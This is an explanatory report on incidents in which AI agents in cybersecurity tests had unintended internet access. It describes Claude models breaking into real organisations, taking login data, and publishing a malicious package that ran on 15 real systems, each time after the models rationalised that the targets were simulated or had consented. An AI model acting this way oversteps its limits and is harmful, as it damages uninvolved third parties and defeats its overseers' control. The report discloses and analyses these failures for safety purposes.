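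OpenAI has also changed its public description of the incident. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services and said that its forthcoming model Astra wasn't involved. The agents that regained access on 19 July came from the same family as Astra but had different later training.

### Real companies that models took for part of a test

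After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six runs led to break-ins at three organisations. In each of the six, the model had to find a flag by breaking into a fictional company's computers. Its instructions said that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a mistake in setting up the tests, which an outside company, Irregular, had built.

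In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January. The first review had missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. The models' beliefs differed from case to case:

| Model | Who was affected | What the model believed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | An unrelated organisation | The machine was part of the exercise | Continued |
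| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | At first that the company was part of the exercise, later that its systems were real | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The owners of 15 systems, including a security company | Publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but this was a simulation | Continued |
| Internal research model | A company it found after scanning about 9,000 targets | At first that the target was simulated, later that it was real | Stopped |

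The models therefore had to judge whether the target was real and whether its owner had agreed to take part. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real, but in two of them it decided that the company must be part of the exercise anyway. It took login details and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data, which Anthropic considers the most serious damage in the original three cases.

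The early version of Opus 4.6 hardly considered that it might be harming an outsider when it attacked someone else's machine. Before the attack, it had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to quit, but couldn't. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that the possibility of an unrelated third party came up in only 1% of the sections of its reasoning. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, 79% of its answers described the machine as built for the exercise and 21% described it as a real machine included in the exercise. None described it as probably belonging to an outsider. These answers may not match what the model believed during the attack, but they fit its reasoning at the time.

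### The package that ran on 15 systems

Mythos 5 harmed people it had never thought of. It found instructions telling the fictional company's staff to install software that didn't exist. It created a harmful package with that name and put it on a public website, expecting the company to install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

One of the 15 systems belonged to a security company that automatically installs new packages to check them for harmful code. Anthropic says Mythos 5 didn't know this company existed when it published the package. The model received the company's login details and used them to get further into the company's systems. In its account, Anthropic doesn't identify the owners of the other 14 systems or say whether the model ever learned who they were.

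The package is a real example of indiscriminate release, because the model didn't need to know whose machines would run it. The model's plan had a fictional target, so everyone the package reached was a bystander. The security company became a target only after the package had run on its system.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because its computers gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. When automated scanners installed the package, it assumed that they were part of the simulation too. It had also tried to get money for a phone number so that it could open an email account. Anthropic thinks a human participant would have realized from this that it was no longer just a test.

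In Matolcsi's scheme, an AI spares people because it suspects that it is in a simulation. The same suspicion made Mythos 5 less careful, because it expected no reward for restraint and thought that no real person could be hurt. Suppose a model gains 10 by capturing the flag and would lose 100, by its own values, if it harmed a real company. It should stop once it thinks the company is more than 10% likely to be real. Mythos 5 could have had such values and still gone ahead, because it had convinced itself that the company was very unlikely to be real. Opus 4.7 knew its target was real, so it must have either cared too little about the harm or assumed, without good evidence, that the company had agreed.

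Anthropic regards the three original incidents as closer to a failure in running the tests than to a failure of the models' values. The false instructions support this view, and the internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real. But better instructions would not necessarily have stopped Opus 4.7, which carried on after discovering the same thing. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5's conduct fell short of what the company wants, whatever the model believed. It also warns that the three original incidents were not a controlled comparison, so the newest model's restraint may not show that newer models are safer.

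Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had noticed the break-in. After finding the January case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, though it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.
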